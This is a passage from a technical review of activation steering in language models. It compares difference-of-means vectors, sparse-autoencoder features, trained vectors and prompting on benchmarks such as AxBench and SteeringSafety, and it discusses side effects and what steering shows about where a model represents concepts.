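If a vector mixes several attributes, another option is to separate them after recording the activations. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this in two stages. They first paired each token's activation from the positive set with the negative-set activation in the same batch that had the highest cosine similarity to it. Because an activation represents both a token and its context, subtracting the activation of a similar token should cancel much of what belongs to the token itself.

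The same negative activation can be the best match for several positive ones, so averaging the matched differences gives the positive mean minus a weighted negative mean, in which negative activations that resemble the positive set count more. Upchurch and colleagues got the same effect by choosing similar faces to average.

In the second stage, Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a small sparse autoencoder on the matched differences. It had 16 components and rebuilt each difference by adding positive amounts of about four of them. They then steered with each component separately, had a language model describe the change, and discarded components whose description was irrelevant, inaccurate or redundant.

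To test consistency, the researchers steered the answers to 128 general instructions. A language model named the main concept that steering had introduced into each answer, and the researchers measured how similar these names were. They tested two contrasts (medical against general text, and unsafe against safe responses) in two models at two layers each. The components scored higher on average than the difference of means in seven of the eight settings. Averaged over all eight, the components scored 0.40 and the difference of means scored 0.23.

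The medical contrast shows why the scores were low. In one setting, the difference of means introduced topics as varied as immune signalling, mouse models and the fuel consumption of heavy traffic, while the components kept more closely to cell signalling, treatments, research findings or diseases. In the one exception among the eight settings, the difference of means for unsafe text scored 0.50 because it represented little besides cyberattacks, which made it consistent but much narrower than the intended attribute. The unsafe vectors also contained components for declining requests, although the positive set consisted of unsafe responses.

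A component can therefore have a consistent effect without isolating the intended attribute. For example, one that always makes the model mention patients would score well without representing medical writing as a whole. Selection also explains part of the gain, because applying the same filter to randomly chosen matched differences improved their scores too. The method also requires the researcher to train an autoencoder, rely on language models to interpret its components, and choose among several vectors instead of having just one.

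### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would work. They measured agreement by the average cosine between the individual pair differences and the vector, which is 0.32 in the example with (1, 3) and (1, −3). Comparing their lengths also indicates agreement, because differences that disagree partly cancel in the average and make the vector shorter. Each difference in the example is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long as the vector, whereas identical differences would be exactly as long as the vector.

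We can also measure agreement by comparing the differences with each other. If we rescale them all to length 1 before averaging, a large set with an average pairwise cosine of r has an average cosine of √r with the mean vector. An average cosine of 0.32 with the mean vector therefore corresponds to an average pairwise cosine of only 0.1.

Braun and colleagues' other measure is separation. It takes the dot product of every training activation with the vector and compares the two sets of scores:

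d′ = |mean positive score − mean negative score| / √[½(variance of positive scores + variance of negative scores)].

d′ is the gap between the averages of the two sets of scores, measured in standard deviations. If both sets follow bell curves with equal spread, a d′ of 1 allows 69% of examples to be classified correctly and a d′ of 2 allows 84%.

Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement or higher d′ tended to have larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Braun reports that these rank correlations are statistically significant. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough to pass the usual 5% threshold, so significance alone doesn't show that either measure predicts well. The two measures also correlate with each other, so they aren't independent evidence.

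Braun also checked separation along the directions of two trained classifiers. Fisher's discriminant separated the two sets completely, even in a poorly steerable dataset. This is weak evidence that the activations represent the behaviour clearly and that averaging fails to find it, because the test used only 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. In that many dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate 1,000 points however they are labelled. Braun also tested the classifiers on the same activations used to train them, and held-out activations would give a fairer test.

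High agreement between the pairs' differences doesn't guarantee a good vector. Formats with instructions or worked examples produced more consistent differences, and in formats without the answer letter, ten pairs were often enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector. Yet those formats steered no better than the others. One likely explanation is that every pair contained the same contrast between two instructions, so the differences consistently reflected the instructions as well as the behaviour. Low agreement can reveal an inconsistent attribute, but a confounder that is the same in every pair raises agreement.

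### Searching, filtering and clustering

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that even when steering results are poor, a useful vector, layer and coefficient often exist but can take many trials to find. "Rank-1 steering" is the paper's term for adding one vector at one layer. Researchers who use the same layer and coefficient for every attribute may therefore mistake a poor setting for a poor vector.

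The study followed the persona-vector procedure with five pairs of system prompts and 100 questions, which gives 500 differences per layer. At each layer, it measured the average pairwise cosine between the differences at the last prompt token, before the model starts its answer. Layers with a high average cosine were more likely to steer well. The steering vectors used activations averaged over the responses instead, because those worked better.

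An automatic search then tried up to 50 combinations of layer and coefficient for each attribute. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement reduced the trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by an average of 39.8% across three model families. The final intervention is as simple as before, but in each trial the model must still generate answers and a second model must judge them.

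Some attributes remained hard to steer. Robertson and colleagues explain this with granularity, their measure of how much the direction changes from one question to another. For instance, all five prompt pairs might give a difference near (1, 0) on one question and near (0, 1) on another. The average, near (0.5, 0.5), then has a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with either direction. Disagreement between prompt pairs on the same question is less serious, since better prompts can remove it.

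Attributes with higher granularity tended to take more trials (a correlation of 0.44) and reach a lower best score (−0.46). Based on the squared correlations, granularity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in each, so it predicts them only weakly. That these attributes tended to score lower even at the best setting found somewhat weakens the argument that the difficulty lies mainly in the search.

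Searching over layers and coefficients doesn't fix anti-steerable inputs either. The search chooses the setting with the best average score, and in the 70/30 example every positive coefficient moves the same 30% of inputs the wrong way. A different layer could help, but the repeated layer search by Tan and colleagues gives little reason to expect that for their worst datasets.

Researchers have also tried filtering out pairs that disagree with the rest, or sorting the pairs into clusters before averaging. Filtering makes sense if the disagreeing pairs are mistakes, such as responses that ignored their instructions. If they represent a real minority, filtering makes the vector worse for that minority. In the 70/30 example, removing the pairs with −1 raises the mean from +0.4 to +1, which suits the majority but pushes the other 30% two and a half times as far in the wrong direction. Clustering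 gives two correct vectors, +1 and −1, but then requires a rule for choosing between them for each new input. The 39.8% saving comes from the narrower choice of layers, so it is not evidence for either method.

### Predicting the outcome from the first tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict whether a steering attempt would succeed. They first collected 1.4 million steered answers, covering 150 attributes and 50 prompts in three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They computed each vector from 50 positive and 50 negative examples, using a difference of means or a probe's weights, and tried many coefficients.

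A language model labelled an answer a success if the answer showed the attribute and still addressed the prompt coherently. It labelled answers that lacked the attribute as understeering and answers that no longer made sense as oversteering. The researchers left out cases in which the attribute already appeared without steering. The table gives success rates for the difference of means, averaged over all coefficients.

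| Model | Surface features | Features of the discourse | Personas and topics | All attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% | 16.1% |

These averages include results from coefficients that are far too small or too large, so they understate what a well-chosen coefficient can achieve. Surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, were the hardest to produce in all three models, but Xie's lower-case vector worked well, so some surface features can be steered with the right settings. Probe weights succeeded more often than the difference of means in the Gemma and Llama models (23.2% and 18.4%) but less often in Qwen (10.7%). The advantage of averaging that Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark found therefore does not always hold.

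The range of coefficients that worked varied greatly between attributes and less between prompts. Fan and colleagues looked for this range without generating full answers. They let the steered model write only a few tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same tokens, so any difference between the two sets of activations came from the vector. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these differences to predict one of the three labels.

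For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier had a macro-F1 of about 0.80 on attributes seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, weights the three labels equally, and has a maximum of 1. Using the predictions to choose a coefficient gave nearly the best achievable success with a small fraction of the compute usually needed for generation.

The classifier doesn't improve the vector, and it requires a large set of labelled steered answers as well as an extra run of the model. Its labels also can't identify anti-steerable inputs, because they count an answer as understeered whether it moved away from the attribute or barely changed. Deciding whether to strengthen or reverse the vector would require a different label.

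### Curved paths

Some attributes, such as the day of the week, follow a cycle, so a straight line can't represent their order. Suppose we want a vector for "one day later" and collect activations for each day as the negative set and for the following day as the positive set. Both sets contain every day equally often, so their means are the same and the difference is zero. The seven displacements around the cycle cancel, even though individual ones, such as Monday to Tuesday, are not zero.

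A straight path from one day to another also causes problems between the two. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart, and the midpoint of the line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. Activations for actual days lie near the edge, so the midpoint is unlike any of them. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, an interactive demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that a straight path can make the model favour words that aren't days.

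Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two of the averages, along either the curve or a straight line.

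To measure how natural the results were, they fitted another curve to the output probabilities the model gives without steering. The table shows each path's average distance from that curve, so a lower number is better.

| Questions about | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer to the natural outputs. It moved probability from each day to its neighbour, while the straight path jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs. The activations they found were closer to the curve than to the straight line, which suggests that the curve reflects how the model uses these representations.

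The straight and curved paths from Monday to Thursday end at the same point, so the straight difference between the two days' averages is enough to change one into the other. The curve is useful for reaching Tuesday and Wednesday on the way, or for moving every input by one day.

The curved method is much more complicated than adding a vector because it needs examples for every value of the attribute, a known order in which to connect them, and a fitted curve on which to locate each input. The experiments also replaced the activation instead of adding to it, which is acceptable when the answer is a single day or letter. But in longer text, the same activation may carry other information that the model needs. Researchers can't list the values of honesty or sycophancy in advance as they can the days of the week, so they would first have to find out whether a curve exists and what its points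 represent.

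## Testing what a vector changes

A vector for formal writing may make every answer more formal but also longer, less accurate or more deferential. A formality score would not detect these other changes, so testing whether the vector changes only formality requires several kinds of measurement.

### Checks for isolation

Test inputs should come from a different source than the examples used to compute the vector. If both come from one dataset, they share its answer format, length and topics, and a vector that has picked up one of these instead of the intended concept can still do well on the test. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a similar finding from 2021, that the meaning a single neuron seemed to have depended on which dataset researchers used to examine it.

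Varying the coefficient in both directions helps to separate what the vector carries from the damage that any large addition causes. Let f(α) be the average score on some test at coefficient α. The change in the score has a part that reverses when the vector's sign does and a part that stays the same:

reversing part = ½ [f(α) − f(−α)]

common part = ½ [f(α) + f(−α)] − f(0)

Suppose formality scores 50 without steering, 62 with the vector added and 34 with it subtracted. The reversing part is 14 and the common part is −2, so the vector mostly changes formality as intended. Suppose also that arithmetic accuracy drops from 70% to 61% when we add the vector and to 63% when we subtract it. The reversing part is only −1 and the common part is −8, which suggests that the vector contains little about arithmetic and that steering lowers accuracy by disturbing the model. The method fails near the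 ends of a scale, because a score of 98% can rise by at most two points however strong the effect is.

Another control is to add a random vector of the same length, but this is fairly easy to beat. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it contains almost none of any attribute. Random vectors had little effect in experiments by Li and colleagues and by Ong and colleagues. A harder control is to shuffle the labels of the examples, compute a difference of means from the shuffled sets, and rescale it to the same length. The shuffled vector contains only sampling error, which is largest in the directions where representations vary most. If it causes the same side effect as the real vector, the side effect doesn't come from the attribute.

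Fluency and general ability need separate tests, such as perplexity, ratings by a second model, or exam questions. A check that takes less compute is the KL divergence, which measures how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities on ordinary prompts. *SteeringSafety* discards any combination of layer and coefficient with an average divergence above 0.1. A divergence of 0.1 would shift two equally likely tokens to probabilities of about 71% and 29%, so settings that pass can still change individual answers.

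The last check is to test a range of behaviours that the vector should not change. A test with only 100 questions could easily miss a side effect of 10 percentage points, because at an accuracy near 50% the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of 7 points. Asking the same questions with and without steering reduces this noise. Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 18 tests at the usual 5% threshold, there will be about one on average even if the vector has no effect.

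### AxBench

Most early studies of steering tested a few methods on a few behaviours, which made the methods hard to compare. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, with 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are short descriptions, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the published labels of a sparse autoencoder's features. Each concept comes with 72 positive and 72 negative training examples, and every method gets two separate scores.

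The detection score measures how well a method recognises text that contains the concept. It is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive text gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. To make the test harder, some negative texts use a related word in a different sense, so a method that reacts only to the word will make mistakes.

For the steering score, the model answers ordinary instructions from another dataset while the method steers it toward the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero makes the overall score zero, so a fluent answer without the concept scores zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions per concept, then scored the best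 strength on five other instructions.

The table gives averages over the four settings. Prompting means asking a language model to write an instruction that brings in the concept. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by training a small change to its activations, and ReFT-r1 is a vector that Wu and colleagues trained to both detect the concept and steer toward it.

| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
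|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe weights | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The difference of means tied for first place at detection, but its steering score was only about a quarter of prompting's. Its steering scores were higher at the earlier layer of each model (0.297 and 0.322) than at the later one (0.178 and 0.158).

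A vector that detects a concept well doesn't necessarily steer well. Probe weights match the difference of means at detecting concepts but steer less than half as well, as the distinction between filters and patterns would predict. Choosing sparse-autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The comparison with probes has the same weakness as the one in the inference-time intervention experiment. The researchers scaled each vector by the largest activation along its direction, so the 14 strengths may have covered a lower range for the probes.

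The training data may also have made the difference of means perform worse. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive responses, while the Gemma model to be steered wrote all the negative ones. By the confounder formula, the difference between the two models' writing styles enters every vector with a weight of 1. The two sets also differ in their types of instruction. For a programming concept, all the positive examples answer programming instructions, but only about 15% of the negative examples do, so programming in general enters the vector with a weight of about 0.85. Prompting avoids both problems because it uses no examples. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 at detection, so the two sets were fairly easy to tell apart despite the hard negatives.

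Wu and colleagues also plotted the ratings against steering strength. Relevance to the instruction fell steadily for every method as the strength rose. The concept rating rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones.

### Trained vectors

AxBench included a plain trained vector, found by gradient descent to make the positive responses more probable, which scored 0.026, the lowest result of all. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, attribute failures like this to training with the coefficient fixed at 1. When they trained the coefficient together with the direction, the same kind of vector scored 0.736 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.821 in the larger one, at the layers where the difference of means had scored 0.297 and 0.322. Both methods add one vector at one layer, so the difference of means scored low because of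 the vector it finds, not because of a limit on what adding a vector can do.

They trained their best vectors on pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. One version of the steering adds the vector at every token, and the other adds it at only four tokens, at the start and end of the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the AxBench steering score, then the accuracy on arithmetic word problems with the same kind of steering. The Qwen scores cover 100 concepts and the arithmetic results cover 50.

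| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | –, 79% | –, 93% | –, 97% |
| Difference of means | 0.297, – | 0.322, – | – |
| Trained vector, every token | 0.769, 6% | 0.886, 4% | 0.982, 7% |
| Trained vector, four tokens | 0.803, 50% | 0.905, 67% | 1.102, 79% |
| Prompting | 0.698, 61% | 1.075, 89% | 1.060, 93% |

Vectors added at every token had some of the highest steering scores but almost destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. AxBench's ratings of fluency and relevance did not reflect this loss, so ability needs a separate test. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since a model that has to mention a bridge while solving a problem is doing two things at once. Judging by the results for prompting, that part is roughly 18 points in the smallest model and 4 in the largest. The researchers did not test difference-of-means vectors on these problems,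 so their effect on arithmetic is unknown.

The arithmetic prompts were also much longer than the AxBench instructions, at about 1,000 tokens versus 20. In the small model, Gemma-2-2B, the four-token vectors' steering score dropped from 0.803 to 0.39, while the every-token vectors' score fell only from 0.769 to 0.70. A vector's score on short instructions was therefore a poor guide to its effect on long ones in that model. In the Qwen model, the four-token vectors still scored well, at 1.08.

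Jørgensen and Hansen point out that comparing vectors with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Most users care only about which method works, and in some cases a vector works better. When Bao and colleagues added an instruction to leave the concept out, written prompts were the worst at overriding it, and trained vectors were better.

### Sparse autoencoders

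*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* prefers a difference of means partly because sparse autoencoders have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. The original AxBench results support this, but later work has narrowed or reversed the gap by choosing better features. Bao and colleagues list a score of 0.546 from such work at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. At the same layer, AxBench had measured 0.191 for sparse autoencoders and 0.322 for the difference of means.

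Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic, to label autoencoder features. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others, dropped those with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but scored below prompting. The comparison favours the autoencoder because the procedure keeps only topics for which the autoencoder has a good feature. A difference of means can represent any topic with enough examples, and a fair test would use the same topics for both methods.

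Xie compared the two methods, using a single feature for each task, and found that the better method depended on the task. In Gemma-2-9B's chat version, the difference of means produced valid JSON, a data format, in 97.6% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best feature. For answers in capital letters, the feature did better, at 81.6% compared with 65.5% for the difference of means. The table shows the base model's accuracy on two sets of arithmetic word problems. "First" and "to" are single words added to the prompt.

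| Method | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.3% | 64.7% |
| Difference of means | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| The word "First" | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 49.1% | 68.6% |
| The word "to" | 48.7% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples | 69.6% | 80.6% |

The difference of means improved accuracy on GSM8K but lowered it by 10 points on SVAMP, which has easier problems. A test on GSM8K alone would have suggested that the vector improves reasoning. The steered model began its answers with "First", and adding that word by hand had almost the same effect on both sets. The vector therefore seems to represent a way of starting an answer, which helps with long problems and hurts with short ones. Few studies compare a vector with the simplest text that has a similar effect, although this control takes little work. Such text doesn't always account for the result. The difference of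 means for JSON made every answer begin with "fastjson", but adding that word to the prompt worked less well than the vector.

### Side effects across behaviours

*SteeringSafety*, first released as SteeringControl, is a set of 18 datasets in nine groups, including hallucination, bias, social behaviours, reasoning and moral and political judgement. The researchers used five methods to steer three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each steered model on all nine groups. Three of the methods use a difference of means. Contrastive activation addition adds it to the model's activations, and the other two remove the activations' component along it.

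The study measures effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If a model avoids hallucination in 60% of cases and steering raises this to 70%, effectiveness is 10/40, or 25%. Entanglement is the typical size of the changes everywhere else:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)² over all other datasets).

Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. If steering raises one score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 10 points.

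Steering against hallucination often changed other behaviours more than hallucination itself. Only two of the 15 combinations of method and model had an effectiveness greater than their entanglement. For contrastive activation addition, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was 0.04, 0.79 and 0.24 in the three models. These ratios are higher than they would be if both quantities were measured in percentage points, because effectiveness is measured as a share of the remaining room for improvement. Interventions against bias had higher ratios in most cases, but none reached 20% effectiveness.

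The side effects also differed between models. Steering against answers that contradict a given text made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B more often with right-leaning ones. Across models, hallucination steering shifted political views by as much as 28% to the left and 25% to the right. These figures measure the change from each model's starting point, not its final position. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring a brand, were the most vulnerable, and in the worst case declined by 76%.

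Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% throughout, so a test of general ability would have missed these shifts. Bao and colleagues, by contrast, found that arithmetic collapsed. Two differences between the studies may explain the different results. The main reasoning tests in *SteeringSafety* are multiple-choice questions, which need only a short answer, whereas a worked solution to an arithmetic problem has many more places where an error could make the answer wrong. The filter on KL divergence in *SteeringSafety* also removes the most disruptive settings.

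Without the filter, steering was more effective against hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. In another test, the vector was added only when the prompt resembled those it was meant for, as judged by the cosine between the prompt's activations and a reference vector. This usually kept most of the effect with fewer side effects. It worked poorly for bias, because prompts about bias look so much like ordinary ones that the vector was often added when it shouldn't have been.

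Two vectors for the same behaviour can have different side effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, a difference-of-means vector (contrastive activation addition) and a principal component both reduced claims that had no basis in the model's training data. The principal component also reduced contradictions of a given text, while the difference-of-means vector increased them. The study suggests superposition as a possible explanation for side effects in general, but didn't test it. Superposition is the idea that a model represents more attributes than its activations have dimensions, so the attributes' directions overlap.

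### Directions that can be read but not steered

Braun found that vectors that separate their training sets better tend to steer better. But a network doesn't necessarily use every attribute that a probe can read from its activations.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, tested whether a model has a usable direction for whether its reasoning so far is correct. They trained a small transformer with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic game in which the player combines some of six given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the player can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. The model writes out its search, including a marker each time it backtracks, and a program can check after every step whether the target is still within reach.

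Probes predicted from the activations whether the final answer would be correct, doing better than chance early in the search and reaching an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then steered with three kinds of vector: probe weights, a difference of means, and a vector trained to make correct final answers more probable. They compared the same 256 problems with and without steering. In one of the best settings, the difference of means corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. The trained vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, but a split at least this favourable would occur by chance 36% of the time. Reversing the sign, changing the strength, using randomly chosen attention heads and steering at other tokens didn't give a consistent gain either. The vectors did change other things, such as how long the model searched and how often it backtracked.

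One explanation is that the probes detect a result of the reasoning. Near the end of a search, the activations may just record whether the target has appeared, and adding that record to a failed search doesn't supply the missing steps. Correctness may also be an inconsistent attribute, since the right next step is to multiply 10 by 50 in one problem and 6 by 75 in another.

The best reply is that the experiment should have steered a specific habit rather than correctness. Vectors for specific habits can work, and Nwadike and colleagues cite studies in which discouraging excessive reflection and changes of approach made larger reasoning models more accurate. They answer that training a vector directly for correct answers should have captured any such habit. That argument holds only if the model has a bad habit to correct, and a small model trained on the output of a good search program may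 not have one. The experiment is also too small to rule out modest gains. With 5 answers corrected and 4 spoiled, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from about −2 to +3 percentage points.

### Edits that work in many places

A successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems about where a network represents an attribute. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated the inference-time intervention experiment on truthfulness with Alpaca, a model with 1,024 attention heads. They chose the 16 heads whose probes were most accurate and added a difference-of-means vector at each. As a control, they did the same at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this would show that the chosen heads represent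 truthfulness.

They then replaced the difference of means with the best edit they could find. For each set of heads, they trained a direction to add and a rule for its strength, to make truthful answers more probable than untruthful ones. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the output weights of all the heads together. It often worked just as well at the random heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited one at a time, 5 matched the full result, and none of the 5 had an accurate probe. If that sample is typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads could each match it on their own.

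This is less surprising given that every head writes to the residual stream, so a trained edit can work through a head that normally has nothing to do with truthfulness. Wang and Veitch attribute the earlier failure at random heads to the vectors. Where a probe is inaccurate, the two averages barely differ, and their difference is mostly noise. The probes and the vectors also came from the same activations, so the success of the vectors did not independently confirm that the probes had found the right heads.

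The trained edits may not have been as local as they appear. The training restricted the added direction to the selected heads, but the strength of the edit depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore have used information about truthfulness from other heads. Wang and Veitch mention that the strength could be constant, but they let it vary to get closer to the best edit. Repeating the test with a constant strength would show whether the other heads affected the result.

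A trained edit shows what someone could make a head do, whereas a difference of means adds a contrast that the model already computes between truthful and untruthful answers, so its effect is better evidence of how the model normally works. The chosen heads did keep a small advantage with trained edits when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch raise the possibility that these heads matter for the model's knowledge, if not for the text it generates, but they don't regard the evidence as rigorous.

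As with locations, a successful edit doesn't show that the network represents the concept in the direction of the vector used. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* compares its vectors for "smile" and "anime" with those from SAEdit, a method based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods produce the intended edits, but the cosine similarities between their vectors were close to zero, so more than one direction can add a smile.

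To show that a network depends on a particular direction or location, researchers would need to do the opposite experiment, removing the component there, leaving the rest of the activation alone, and checking whether the attribute disappears from ordinary outputs. For Wang and Veitch, the strongest standard is to show that a location is unique or at least necessary. Anyone who wants to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads would have to meet that standard. Someone who only wants to steer the model can use any location that works, as long as the side effects are acceptable.
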